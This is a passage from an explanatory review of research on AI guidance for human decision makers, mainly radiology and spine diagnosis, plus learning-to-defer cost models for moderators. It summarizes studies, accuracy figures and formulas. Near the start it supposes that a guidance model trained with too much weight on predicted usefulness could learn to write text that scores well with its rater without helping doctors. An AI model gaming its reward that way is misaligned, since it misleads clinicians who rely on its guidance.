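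where $E$ is the model's error on ordinary captions, $Q$ is the predicted usefulness of its guidance, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much usefulness counts. If $\lambda$ is too high, the model may learn to write text that scores well with the second model without helping a doctor.

The 2023 paper tests only whether the second model can learn the ratings, which no person supplied. The researchers calculated them from labels in existing radiology reports, adding a point for each condition present and subtracting one for each absent. In a longer account, *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) report that the finished method produces guidance that can lead to good diagnoses, but acknowledge that it may contain false statements.

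Later versions avoid the extra training. In *MedGellan* (2025), a language model writes guidance from a patient's records, and other models use that guidance to predict diagnoses. A small Llama model's F1 score for broad groups of diseases rose from 0.35 with the notes taken on the patient's arrival to 0.48 with the guidance instead. The paper leaves tests with doctors to future work.

*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to choose which diseases the guidance should discuss. Its system, ConfGuide, first flags possible findings on a chest X-ray, using a threshold that caps the average share of real findings it misses. A second model then writes reasons for and against each flagged finding, and must note when nothing in the image supports one side.

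In the main tests, two AI models simulated the doctor. Guidance raised their F1 scores from 47.1 to 50.8 and from 42.3 to 48.9, but it could also lead them to reject correct findings. The first stage flagged 81% of the real cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), and without guidance both simulated doctors kept that 81%. With guidance, one kept only 40% of all real cases and the other 56%.

The researchers also set a very loose cap on missed findings, at 45%, and the system missed about 43% on the test images. Neither the simulated doctors nor real ones could restore a finding that the first stage had left out, whatever guidance they received. Two clinicians also tried the system, making 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues say that it helped with some findings and not with others, and that reliable conclusions require a much larger study.

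### Guided deferral with language models

Learning to guide saves no staff time on easy cases, because a person still decides all of them. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) keeps deferral and adds guidance only to the deferred cases. The language model reads reports of spinal scans and looks for three disorders at six levels of the spine. It handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person, with its best reason for the diagnosis, its best reason against, a conclusion and a probability.

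In one example, the question is whether a nerve opening at the base of the spine is too narrow, a condition called foraminal stenosis. The reason in favour is that the report describes a narrowing that presses on the nerve, and the only reason against is that the report never names the condition. The model puts the probability at 60%. A reader who knows what the term means can see that the first reason is much stronger, and might well put the probability higher.

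Strong and colleagues tested the guidance on 20 biomedical researchers who were not specialists in spinal disorders. Each judged the 30 cases with the model's least certain predictions. If a participant's answer matched the model's prediction, that answer was final. Otherwise, the participant read the guidance and could change the answer.

Every participant became more accurate, and on average they ended up more accurate than the model alone. They were also significantly more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong. The case for explanation-assisted review depends on this selective use, which few other experiments have found on low-confidence cases.

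However, the guidance included a conclusion and a probability, so the result supports giving reasons together with a verdict, not evidence alone. Participants also learned that the model disagreed with them as soon as the guidance appeared. A simple message such as "the model disagrees, please check again" might have produced some of the improvement, but no group received one. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, the participant got no second chance to catch it.

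When the AI was wrong, Jain and colleagues' raters did worse with reasons and a verdict, which seems to conflict with Strong and colleagues' result. One explanation is that Strong and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before they saw the model's. Another is that they could check the reasons against the whole report, whereas a fact-checker has to look for sources elsewhere. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which of these matters.

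### Choosing what to show to whom

If the best display depends on the case and the reviewer, software could learn to choose it. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, describe a deferral system that can use the AI's answer, ask a radiologist who works alone, or ask one who also sees the AI's output. They tested it on radiologists' recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI help.

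| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| The AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI help | 92.3% |
| System that chooses between the AI and unassisted radiologists | 92.0% |
| System that chooses among all three | 97.5% |

The best version sent 38% of the decisions to people. It did no better when given the AI's output than when given only the finding in question, one of 14, and adding the image made it worse. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple list of the findings for which radiologists should see the AI's output.

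The comparison with ordinary deferral may overstate the new system's advantage. The AI was better than radiologists on some findings and worse on others, so a system that chose between them should have beaten both. Sun, Strong and Noble suggest that ordinary deferral failed to do so because it had too little training data. The readings came from real radiologists, but the researchers had to pool them into one composite expert, and they simulated the effect of AI help in two larger datasets. No radiologist used the finished system. A radiologist who did might start to infer something from whether the AI's output appeared, as Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians may have done with missing scores.

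A site with several moderators and several kinds of evidence has a harder choice. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, show why it should choose the person and the evidence together. The best pair is the one with the lowest total of expected loss, the expert's fee and the price of the advice:

$$\min_{j,k}\; \big(\text{expected loss of expert } j \text{ with advice } k\big) + \beta_j + \gamma_k$$

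Here $\beta_j$ is the expert's fee and $\gamma_k$ is the price of the advice, which is zero if there is none. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, and the only available advice is the rest of the thread, at a price of 0.03:

| Reviewer | Fee | Error rate alone | Error rate with thread | Total cost alone | Total cost with thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior moderator | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
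| Senior moderator | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

A system that chose the reviewer first, based on unassisted performance, would pick the senior moderator, but the cheapest option is to show the junior moderator the thread. The system has to choose before it sees the thread's contents, so it relies on how much such threads have helped each moderator with similar comments.

Training such a system is harder than it looks from the formula. Montreuil and colleagues prove that one natural method, which multiplies a penalty for the choice of expert by a penalty for the choice of advice, can settle on the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one version of the method scores each expert by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two costs, and picks the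 expert with the lower score. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the method picks the second. The first expert's score is higher because it includes the cost with advice, even though the best choice uses no advice.

Their own method estimates the error rate of every pair directly and then adds the known fees. It had the lowest average cost at every advice fee they tried, on both a fact-checking task and a fraud task, but the margins were small. In one fact-checking comparison, its average cost was 0.576, against 0.584 for a standard alternative. All the "experts" in these tests were models, so the results show that the method can choose between fixed decision-makers but don't show whether it would help people.

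The support that helps a person can change as they gain experience. A system trained on Jain and colleagues' second wave would have learned to show evidence to newcomers, but by the last wave it would have been slowing them down for almost no gain. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that keeps learning which form of support suits each person as they work, and tests it in simulations and with people. To learn from a person's decisions, such a tool needs the same hard-to-get feedback as a moderator who is learning to read confidence scores.
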